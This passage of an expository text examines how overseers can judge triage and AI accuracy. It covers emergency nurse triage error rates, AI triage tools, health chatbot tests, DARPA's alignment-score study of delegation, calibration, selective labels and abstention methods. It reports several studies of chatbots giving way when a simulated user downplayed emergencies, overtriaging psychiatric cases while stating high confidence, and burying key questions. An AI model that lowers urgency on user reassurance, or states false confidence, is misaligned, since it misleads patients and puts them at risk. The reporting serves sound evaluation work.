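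Sax and colleagues measured both errors in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, between 2016 and 2020. By their definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of patients and overtriaged 28.9 percent, or almost nine patients for each one undertriaged. This ratio doesn't show how the nurses weighed the two errors, because that depends on how many more patients they would overtriage to avoid undertriaging one more.

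The 3.3 percent also looks reassuring partly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses put only 65.9 percent of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention in levels I and II, and they rated 83.4 percent of the other patients as less urgent. Both figures are worse than those of the human judge in the example above. Some misses were much more serious than others. Of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour, 46.8 percent got level II, which is one level too low but still near the front of the queue, and 14.1 percent got level III or lower.

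Some groups had higher risks of both undertriage and overtriage. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6 percent higher risk of overtriage. If nurses had only been less cautious with Black patients, undertriage would have been higher and overtriage lower. Because both were higher, nurses seem to have judged the severity of illness less accurately in Black patients than in White patients, and a different threshold would not correct that.

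### Reconstructing how urgent a patient was

The records of those 5.3 million patients did not include their true urgency, so Sax and colleagues inferred it from what happened to them afterward. Five emergency physicians and three nurses listed drugs, procedures and other events, and ranked them in four levels of seriousness. Level 1 includes mechanical ventilation, admission to intensive care and death in the department, if they occurred within an hour of arrival. A program then compared each patient's record with the nurse's rating. A patient at ESI level III counted as undertriaged if any level 1 or 2 intervention followed, and as overtriaged if the staff used fewer than two kinds of resources.

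Eight clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with it 96 percent of the time. They had also written the definitions it uses, so their agreement shows that the program applies the definitions as intended, but not whether the definitions capture urgency.

More seriously, the reconstruction relies on the treatment patients received, which the triage rating influenced. Suppose a patient arrives with an early blood infection. If the nurse chooses level II, a doctor gives antibiotics quickly, the patient recovers without intensive care, and the rating may look too high in the record. If the nurse chooses level III, the same patient, who was just as urgent on arrival, may get much worse in the waiting room and need a ventilator, and the record will show undertriage.

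A triage rating can also affect the care later used to judge whether the rating was right. A doctor who sees level II may order a scan and blood tests to be safe, and those two resources are enough for the patient not to count as overtriaged. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that triage may have biased doctors' later use of resources. They also note that emergency doctors can differ twofold in how much they use, so the same patient might have a different "true" urgency with another doctor.

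The study counted some level III patients as undertriaged because of the type of drug they received. About half of these patients received concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution that doctors inject to treat low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that a higher rating might have brought the patients given dextrose an earlier meal or glucose check. Some of them may have arrived with normal blood sugar that fell while they waited. In that case, the wait led to the treatment that was counted as evidence of undertriage.

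Error rates can change greatly with the outcome used to judge triage decisions. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* scored the ESI in 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness by the unit to which the hospital admitted them, and reports 1.3 percent undertriage and 65.5 percent overtriage. Part of the difference from the Californian figures must come from the patients, who were few and had worrying symptoms. But a patient with chest pain can need urgent tests and still go home the same day, and scoring by admission would count the urgent rating as an error.

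### Decision support in emergency departments

AI systems that help nurses with triage learn from the same kind of record. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a system that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses age, vital signs, the main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the final decision.

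This software applies Pauker and Kassirer's idea. Its thresholds contain a judgment about how bad each error is, whether or not anyone at the hospital has discussed that judgment.

The evaluation compared 180 days before the change with 180 days after it at each site, covering 170,723 visits. After the change, nurses placed 35.4 percent of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9 percent, and 39.7 percent in the middle level, down from 48.8 percent. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin attributes about 16 of those 19 minutes to the system after adjusting for other factors. The departments saw 9.6 percent more patients without adding staff or space.

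Moving patients to lower triage levels is an improvement only if nurses moved the right ones. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, an account of the clinical study behind these figures, reports that nurses using the tool were also more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care. If so, over-triage and under-triage may both have fallen, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hospitals, and employees of the tool's vendor co-wrote the economic evaluation. Some outcomes, such as admission, are also decisions that doctors make knowing the triage level the tool helped to set.

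The estimated cost of an error depends heavily on the accounting method. The extra patients added $12.6 million to the hospital's operating margin if most of its costs are treated as fixed, but $0.9 million if every visit is charged the same average cost, as is usual in public policy studies. An hour of bed time lost to a false alarm is therefore worth far more under the first method.

There is less evidence about AI triage outside hospitals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates from 2 to 17.2 percent and overtriage rates from 8 to 29 percent. The lowest undertriage rate came from a study that may have counted only errors that could cause harm. No study reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage. In one study, 53 percent of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency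 department within 48 hours. They may not have needed to go, or they may have ignored good advice, and the visit records alone don't show which.

### Chatbots that advise patients directly

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. Three physicians agreed on the right level of urgency for 60 written scenarios. The team presented each scenario to the chatbot in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, a lack of insurance, or a friend who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot handled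 strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but undertriaged 52 percent of the emergencies and overtriaged 65 percent of the non-urgent cases. In one asthma case, the chatbot mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use, in which people ask follow-up questions and so give the chatbot more context (Word & Brown, *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in more detail in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the 52 percent is 33 answers out of 64, and that all 64 come from 16 versions of just four scenarios, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma scenarios produced 28 of the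 33 errors. A clinician who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

They also ran the original scenarios on six other leading models. In the original format, where the chatbot had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions, the six models undertriaged the four emergencies in 17 percent of their answers. When the team rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50 percent. It was 21 percent when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter. Every prose answer scored as a miss advised seeing a doctor the same day, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms returned. The scoring had no category for same-day care, so these answers counted as advice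 to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

A patient with ketoacidosis who waits two days may die, while one who checks their glucose and goes in that afternoon probably loses little. An undertriage rate that counts both as the same error cannot be used to calculate expected harm. Still, the reply does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and four scenarios are too few to show whether the rate of missed emergencies is low or high.

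A chatbot that can ask questions could test before treating, but models do not always use that option well. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' messages in stages and checked what each answer told the patient to do at that point. Where the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5 percent of answers did only that, even after an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. One model told a dizzy user to sit down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, explained some common causes, and only then asked the questions that mattered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard advice that depends on the patient's next reply as a sensible first turn. Hua and colleagues worry that a dizzy person will not find the next step in it. Both views seem right, and a score that depends on which one the evaluator shares reflects a preference about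 how to give advice as well as skill at triage.

In a longer conversation, unlike a single question, the user can also talk a chatbot out of a correct judgment. *SIM-UT (2026)* simulated conversations with triage chatbots built on three models. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated user then played down the symptoms without adding any medical facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation. A parent's reassurance that it is probably nothing should hardly change the probability of meningitis. User ratings are unlikely to reveal the fault, since a parent who hopes the child is fine will find the answer helpful.

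Chatbots show the opposite bias in psychiatric triage. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency. In 97.1 percent of their errors, the chatbots overestimated the urgency. They undertriaged 5.5 percent of the emergencies, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They correctly triaged only 19.6 percent of the cases in which the patient needed assessment within a week.

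A chatbot that called everything an emergency would undertriage nobody, so the 5.5 percent undertriage figure has to be read alongside the 97.1 percent figure. The chatbots behave as if a miss were far worse than a false alarm, which may well be right for one suicidal user. But if one in a thousand of ChatGPT Health's reported daily users made a needless emergency visit, that would be 40,000 visits a day. American emergency departments handle about 400,000 a day, though not all of those users are American. A threshold that suits each user may still burden hospitals with needless visits.

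The chatbots' stated confidence would not have helped anyone tell good advice from bad, because they reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of cases, including every emergency they undertriaged. The answer key was also uncertain. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63 percent of the time.

### Delegating when experts disagree

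Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a patient is to attempt suicide, and some is about what to do once everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a medic with one stretcher finds two soldiers with the same wound and the same chance of survival, and one of them caused the accident that injured both. Medics may disagree about whether causing the accident should affect who gets the stretcher, and no later outcome will show who was right.

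In March 2022, DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to study whether people would delegate such decisions to a machine. SoldierMod reports that its manager, Matt Turek, described difficult decisions as ones where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists, amid uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Without correct answers to compare against, the programme could not use an error rate as grounds for trust. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, writes that the programme defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate. It set out to predict that willingness from an "alignment score", which measures how closely the machine's way of deciding matches the person's.

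McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them recruited as combat medics. The team first used test scenarios to measure four attributes of each participant:

- how much weight they give to a patient's own responsibility for the situation
- how much they favour members of their own unit
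- how far they put their own safety first
- whether they would rather search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

Each participant then saw decisions by three AI systems and rated their trust in each system. One was set to match the participant's attributes, one was set to differ from them as much as possible, and the third was a baseline with no such setting.

Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The result for delegation was clearer, with participants choosing the matched system over the baseline 85 percent of the time when they had to pick one. Both options were machines, so this does not show how many medics would rather delegate than decide for themselves.

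It is also unclear how far anyone should want this kind of trust. A medic who strongly favours their own unit may prefer a machine that does the same, but the wounded of other units could reasonably object. They and the medic disagree about costs B and C, and matching the machine to the medic settles the disagreement in the medic's favour. An army might prefer to set the priorities openly for everyone.

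A high alignment score also doesn't show that the machine has its facts right. Two systems could share a medic's priorities exactly while one of them regularly mistook internal bleeding for shock from pain. The medic would have the same reason to feel comfortable with both. To find the dangerous one, someone would have to compare the systems' estimates of who was bleeding with what surgeons later found. That part of triage does have correct answers, though they are often late and incomplete.

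The programme's second phase began in April 2025. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that this phase aims at delegation with no human in the loop and extends the work to cybersecurity. Defenders there also face conflicts of value, such as whether to shut down a hospital's network to stop an intruder. But a machine that shares its operator's values can still be wrong about whether there is an intruder, which is a question of fact.

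## What a track record on checked cases says about unchecked ones

A triage threshold is useful only if the probabilities a doctor compares with it are accurate, and people can check their accuracy only on past cases where the right answer became known. An overseer then has to decide how much to infer from those cases about a new one that nobody can check.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated assessor rates claims at 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are true. *Discrimination* is how well an assessor gives higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. In the table, three assessors rate the same 100 claims, of which 50 are true.

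| Assessor | Stated probability | Claims given that probability | True claims among them | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 50 | 35 | 0.21 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 0.21 |
| C | 95% | 50 | 35 | 0.27 |
| C | 5% | 50 | 15 | 0.27 |

A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell true claims from false ones. B is calibrated and discriminates moderately well. C sorts the claims exactly as B does but is badly overconfident.

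The *Brier score* in the last column reflects both skills. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. When C rates a claim at 95 percent, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. C is overconfident enough to score worse than A, even though A has no knowledge of the claims.

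Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the share of claims that are true times the share that are false, which here is 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the share of true claims in each group and the share overall, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for both B and C. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of true claims, which is zero for B and 0.25² = 0.0625 for C.

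Anyone who has seen the table can correct C by treating its 95 percent as 70 percent, but no such adjustment would improve A's numbers. The correction to C will work on new claims only if C is as overconfident about them as it was about the checked ones.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

Suppose the developer of the treaty system tells the official that it got 95 percent of its past questions right. The official may conclude that the treaty report is about 95 percent likely to be right, reasoning like this:

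1. The system was right in 95 percent of the cases that people could check.
2. The cases that people cannot check are like the checked ones in everything that affects the system's accuracy.
3. So the system is right in about 95 percent of the unchecked cases too.

People rarely state the second premise, but without it they can conclude very little from the record. If people have checked a tenth of a system's assessments and found 95 percent of those correct, the system's accuracy across all its assessments could be anywhere from 9.5 to 99.5 percent.

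It is often reasonable to assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. If a laboratory picks blood samples at random for a second analysis, the remaining samples should be similar to those it picked. But in most situations that concern an overseer, nobody picked the checked cases at random.

### No errors in 300 cases

Even a random sample can be too small to rule out a low error rate. Suppose a hospital checks a random sample of 300 of an AI system's scan readings and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the hospital can therefore rule out only error rates above about 1 percent. After n cases without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n.

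An error rate of 1 percent may be acceptable for one hospital but not for an insurer that settles 10,000 claims a day, which would make 100 wrong decisions daily. To show that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need to check about 30,000 claims and find no errors.

The limit is much weaker for any small group within the sample. If only six of the 300 patients were children, the perfect record on those six would be compatible with an error rate of 39 percent among children. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. The 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health test all came from four scenarios, so they are much weaker evidence than answers about 64 different patients would have been.

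Calibration is just as hard to establish from a few cases. Suppose the treaty system has rated ten earlier claims at 90 percent and seven of them came true. A perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time, so the official has some reason to suspect overconfidence but no proof. More cases would settle the matter if they were the right kind.

### Selective labels

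When people learn the true answer only for cases they treated in a certain way, collecting more cases may not help. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system flags 150 patients, 70 of whom have the disease, and the clinic tests only those 150.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged and not tested | 30 | 820 | 850 |

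The clinic's records contain 70 patients with the disease, and the system flagged all of them, so its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients that it catches, appears to be 100 percent. The true figure is 70 percent, because the system missed another 30 ill patients, who went home without a test. Collecting records in the same way from a million patients would not correct this error.

The clinic still knows that 47 percent of the flagged patients are ill, which is what a doctor needs to know about a patient with a flag. But it doesn't know how many of the 850 patients without a flag are ill, so as far as its own data show, the sensitivity could be anything from 8 percent, if all of them are, to 100 percent, if none are. Some of the 30 ill patients without a flag may come back when they get worse. If ten do, the apparent sensitivity falls to 88 percent, which is closer to the truth but still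 too high.

Selective testing can also distort a comparison between a person and a machine. If the clinic tests only the patients a nurse is worried about, the nurse seems to catch every case. When the AI system flags an ill patient whom the nurse has cleared, nobody runs the test, so the record doesn't show that the system was right.

The bail score has the same gap. Training a system on such records makes the problem worse, because the system gets no examples of dangerous cases that people wrongly cleared or harmless ones that they wrongly detained.

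### Questions chosen because they have answers

A test needs cases with known answers, and those cases may differ from the rest for that reason. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask a patient, choose tests one at a time, and revise their working diagnosis as results arrive.

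In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested starts with a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. A second AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and answers the system's questions. If the system orders a test that is not in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A third model scores the final diagnosis against the known one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

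The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases to teach doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it got 80 percent right and the physicians got 47 percent.

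The second set of cases makes the result much more convincing because it shows that the system's skill extends beyond famous puzzles. But the system's lead shrank from 47 points to 33 as the cases became more ordinary. Two sets are too few to tell whether it would shrink further among people with mild headaches, where physicians have far more practice.

Both sets also contain only patients whose diagnosis somebody eventually recorded, so a patient whose illness nobody could diagnose cannot appear. The emergency cases come from a hospital database of about 425,000 stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*), but the benchmark can use only stays with a recorded diagnosis to score against. The gatekeeper's invented results may also be tidier than real ones, which are sometimes wrong.

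An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), acknowledges that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the team could not measure false positives. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 80 percent of serious illnesses but also diagnoses one in 5 percent of people who have none. Among 1,000 people at a family practice, ten of them seriously ill, it would make 8 correct diagnoses and about 50 false ones. A benchmark without healthy patients would give it the same score as a system that made the same correct diagnoses and no false ones. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

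For forecasts, the main restriction is time. AI systems have become very good at questions that resolve within months. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

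Such results are good evidence about the next question of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050. Suppose one forecaster gives a government a 1 percent chance of falling each month, and another gives it 0.5 percent. Over three months, these rates imply a 97.0 and a 98.5 percent chance of survival, and it would take several hundred such questions to show who was right. Over 24 years, they imply a 6 and a 24 percent chance. An error that is hard to detect in short forecasts can therefore make a long one badly wrong.

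Checkable questions may also differ from uncheckable ones in subject matter. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested leading AI models on 42 questions about the Middle East war that began in February 2026, giving them only news from before each event. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors. Oil shipments and prices are also easier to verify than leaders' motives. If most of the treaty system's past questions were about trade and troop movements, its record may make it look better at judging a cabinet's intentions than it is.

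People sometimes turn an uncheckable judgment into a checkable one before scoring it. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this with 41 American intelligence reports. In their fictional example, a report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence". The corresponding question is whether two groups will clash before a certain date, where a clash means at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. Experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 such questions. A prediction market, in which intelligence staff traded on the same questions, was on average 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

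This rewriting makes scoring possible, but a report can be right about rising violence and wrong about the 100 deaths. Similarly, whether the government withdraws by June is a clear question, but the treaty report is about what the government intends, and governments sometimes change their minds or fail to do what they intended.

### Repairing the record

One remedy is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. The chemist Lavinda (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Known Good, Known Bad*, asking the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate a correct set of laboratory results and five altered copies, each in a separate conversation. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

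The correct set tests for needless doubt, since a system that objected to everything would find every planted error. ChatGPT raised speculative concerns about the correct results but kept the right calculation. In one altered case it spotted a mistake in the units but still drew the wrong conclusion, so finding an error and repairing it need separate scores. With only five errors, the true detection rate when first asked could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

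Evaluators who use planted cases assume that the system cannot tell them from real ones and that real errors resemble the ones people thought to plant. The first assumption is doubtful if the planted cases are neater than real ones. The second is a bigger problem for the treaty system, because an evaluator who invents a foreign cabinet must also invent its intentions. The test would then partly measure whether the system shares the evaluator's ideas about how governments behave.

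Evaluators can instead use real cases whose outcomes they know and withhold those outcomes from the system. The ministry could give the system the documents available before a past treaty crisis and compare its answer with the archives. This works only if the system did not learn the outcome in training. Li, Li and Zhou cite research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened does not work reliably, so they chose a war that began after the models' training ended. The early MAI-DxO study hid its 56 most recent cases from the developers. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older cases.

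Archives are also a selective sample, because governments open some files and keep others closed, perhaps because those concern the most sensitive decisions. And a system's accuracy about the cabinets of the 1980s may not carry over to today's.

Random audits deal directly with selective labels. Suppose the clinic also tests 85 randomly chosen patients from the 850 whom the AI system did not flag. It should find about three with the disease. Since it tested a tenth of the group, it can estimate that the system missed 30, which gives the correct sensitivity of 70 percent. But the estimate is imprecise because misses are rare. Three cases among 85 are compatible with about 6 to 85 missed patients, or a sensitivity between 92 and 45 percent.

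An audit requires a good check and people's willingness to let cases be chosen for it at random. Giving a few dozen extra patients a blood test is easy to defend. To audit the bail score the same way, a court would have to release at random some defendants it would otherwise detain, and the public might reasonably object. The treaty report can't be audited this way because no test exists for it.

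If nobody will choose patients for testing at random, statisticians can sometimes correct for how people chose whom to test. Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 850 unflagged patients have a fever. The doctors test 30 of these and find 12 ill, then test 80 of the other 800 and find one ill. That makes 13 ill patients in 110 tests. Applying that rate to all 850 would give about 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 41 percent. But the doctors tested feverish patients much more often than the rest. If the clinic estimates each group separately, it gets 20 missed cases among patients with a fever and 10 among the others, for the correct total of 30.

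The correction assumes that, within each group, the doctors' choice of whom to test was unrelated to who was ill. If they picked the feverish patients who also looked pale, and did not write that down, the estimate will be too high and no one will be able to tell from the records. The method also fails if no one in a group is tested, because there are then no results from which to estimate that group's rate of illness.

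All these remedies need known correct answers for at least some cases like the unchecked ones. Without them, an overseer can only try to estimate accuracy from evidence such as agreement between systems, or argue that skill on easier tasks carries over to harder ones.

### How good is the human alternative?

An official who rejects the treaty report because the system's record is thin will probably rely on a person instead, and that person's record has gaps too. Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts later determined what had happened.

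The analysts did very well. Of their 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent, and the Brier score was 0.074. They were also well calibrated, though they tended to be underconfident, because events they thought likely happened more often than they predicted and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Forecasts looking more than six months ahead distinguished events that happened from those that didn't as well as shorter ones did. This is mildly encouraging for longer-range judgments, though few of these forecasts looked more than a year ahead.

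But the 1,514 forecasts came from a larger set of 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of the judgments were explanations of why something had happened, and another 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. They also left out forecasts too vague to express as a number and, in the main analysis, those with unclear outcomes. When they included these last two groups by giving the missing cases intermediate values, the Brier score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10. They could not do this for the explanations, so even this unusually good record does not cover an analyst's account of what a foreign leader is trying to achieve.

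Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges, and collected 63,130 judgments. Claims they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. Like assessor C, they had real knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their score.

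Much of the difference probably comes from how people made the judgments. Friedman's officials worked alone, answering 30 to 40 questions in a quick survey, and he says the results measure intuition. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. Friedman suggests that an organisation may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

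The questions differed as well. Most of Friedman's were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This difference alone does not explain the officials' overconfidence, which was even greater for the forecasts in his survey. A more likely influence is who chose the questions. The analysts mostly decided what to forecast and could stick to matters they understood, whereas the officials had to answer the questions they were given. Easy questions might explain the analysts' high accuracy, but they do not fully explain the underconfidence, which was stronger on the forecasts that experts rated as harder.

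A claim of "90 percent" therefore means very different things from the two groups. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by reading 75 percent as 90 and 90 percent as certain. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. The same correction would turn the surveyed officials' "90 percent" claims, which were true 58 percent of the time, into certainties. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

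Officials can improve with very little help. Friedman gave a random group a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 of those who did not get the explanation but still worse than they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time.

The ministry should therefore ask how its specialist reached the view that the government will stay in the treaty. A written forecast that colleagues have challenged resembles the Canadian forecasts, while a quick answer in a corridor resembles the survey answers. One advantage of the AI system is that the ministry can quickly test it on thousands of old questions, whereas 15 analysts took more than six years to produce 1,514 usable forecasts. But developers often replace AI systems, and a track record applies only to the version that was tested.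 An official who judged AI forecasters by their results from spring 2025 would have badly underrated those of summer 2026, and a new version could also be worse at something nobody has tested.

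## Systems that abstain when they are likely to be wrong

An AI system may give some sign of which of its answers are doubtful, even when nobody can tell which are wrong. In *selective prediction*, the system answers the cases it is likely to get right and *abstains* on the rest, leaving them to someone else. If this works, the overseer receives fewer wrong answers without having to identify which answers are wrong.

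C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a system should abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and an abstention cost c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c. The system should therefore abstain when

1 − p > c

The system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds c, the penalty for abstaining. The reasoning is the same as for a doctor's treatment threshold. If c is 0.2, the system should answer whenever it is more than 80 percent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether the system is 88 or 96 percent sure makes no difference, because it answers either way.

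On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has at least an even chance of being right. So if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error, the system should always answer.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong when it answers them all. The table shows what happens as it withholds its least confident answers.

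| Cases withheld | Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Total cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | 75 |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 3.8% | 70 |
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 105 |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat at 10 percent, because withholding 200 cases would remove about 20 errors and 180 right answers. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system could withhold exactly the 100 errors and have zero selective risk at 90 percent coverage. A developer can get a very low selective risk by having the system answer only the easiest cases, so the figure means little unless coverage is reported with it.

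Chow's rule gives a point on this curve. Errors would have made up 45 percent of the first 100 cases withheld and 25 percent of the next 100. Both rates are above 20 percent, so withholding those cases is worthwhile. Only about 8 percent of the following 300 would have been errors, which is too few to justify withholding them.

### Who takes the withheld cases

At 80 percent coverage, the 200 withheld cases contain 70 of the AI's 100 errors, and someone still has to decide those cases. If a human decides them and gets 25 percent wrong, those 50 errors plus the AI's remaining 30 make 80, down from 100. If the human gets 45 percent wrong, the total rises to 120, even though the AI's selective risk is still 3.8 percent. Abstention reduces total errors only if the human does better than the AI on the withheld cases, which here means getting less than 35 percent wrong.

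The human's overall error rate is not enough to determine whether deferral helps. Suppose a doctor would get only 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong, fewer than the AI. If all her errors fall among the 200 withheld cases, perhaps because blurred images are hard for everyone, deferral results in 110 errors in total, and the clinic would do better to let her decide every case. Another doctor might get 20 percent of cases wrong whether or not the AI finds them hard. He would make 200 errors alone, twice as many as the AI, but if he decided only the withheld cases, he and the AI would make only 70 errors together.

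The cost of abstaining therefore varies from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accordingly writes it as c(x), where x is the case. In *learning to defer*, the system estimates this cost by modelling the person who will take over. It hands over the case when

Pr(AI wrong | case) > Pr(human wrong | case) + cost of the human's time

According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Madras and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018 that compared the model's confidence with the human's. Training such a system normally requires both the human's answer and the correct answer for each past case. Later researchers found ways to train with missing human answers, or to learn from a few examples how a new expert tends to judge.

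People also change, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. A doctor who used to see a mix of easy and hard scans may tire if software sends her only hard ones. If her error rate on those cases rises from 25 to 45 percent, deferring to her will add 20 errors where it used to prevent 20, and the system will keep doing so until someone updates its model of her.

### What conformal methods guarantee

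*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that holds even if the system's probabilities are badly wrong. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a set of answers, which is large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the system did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score that is higher the worse the system did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
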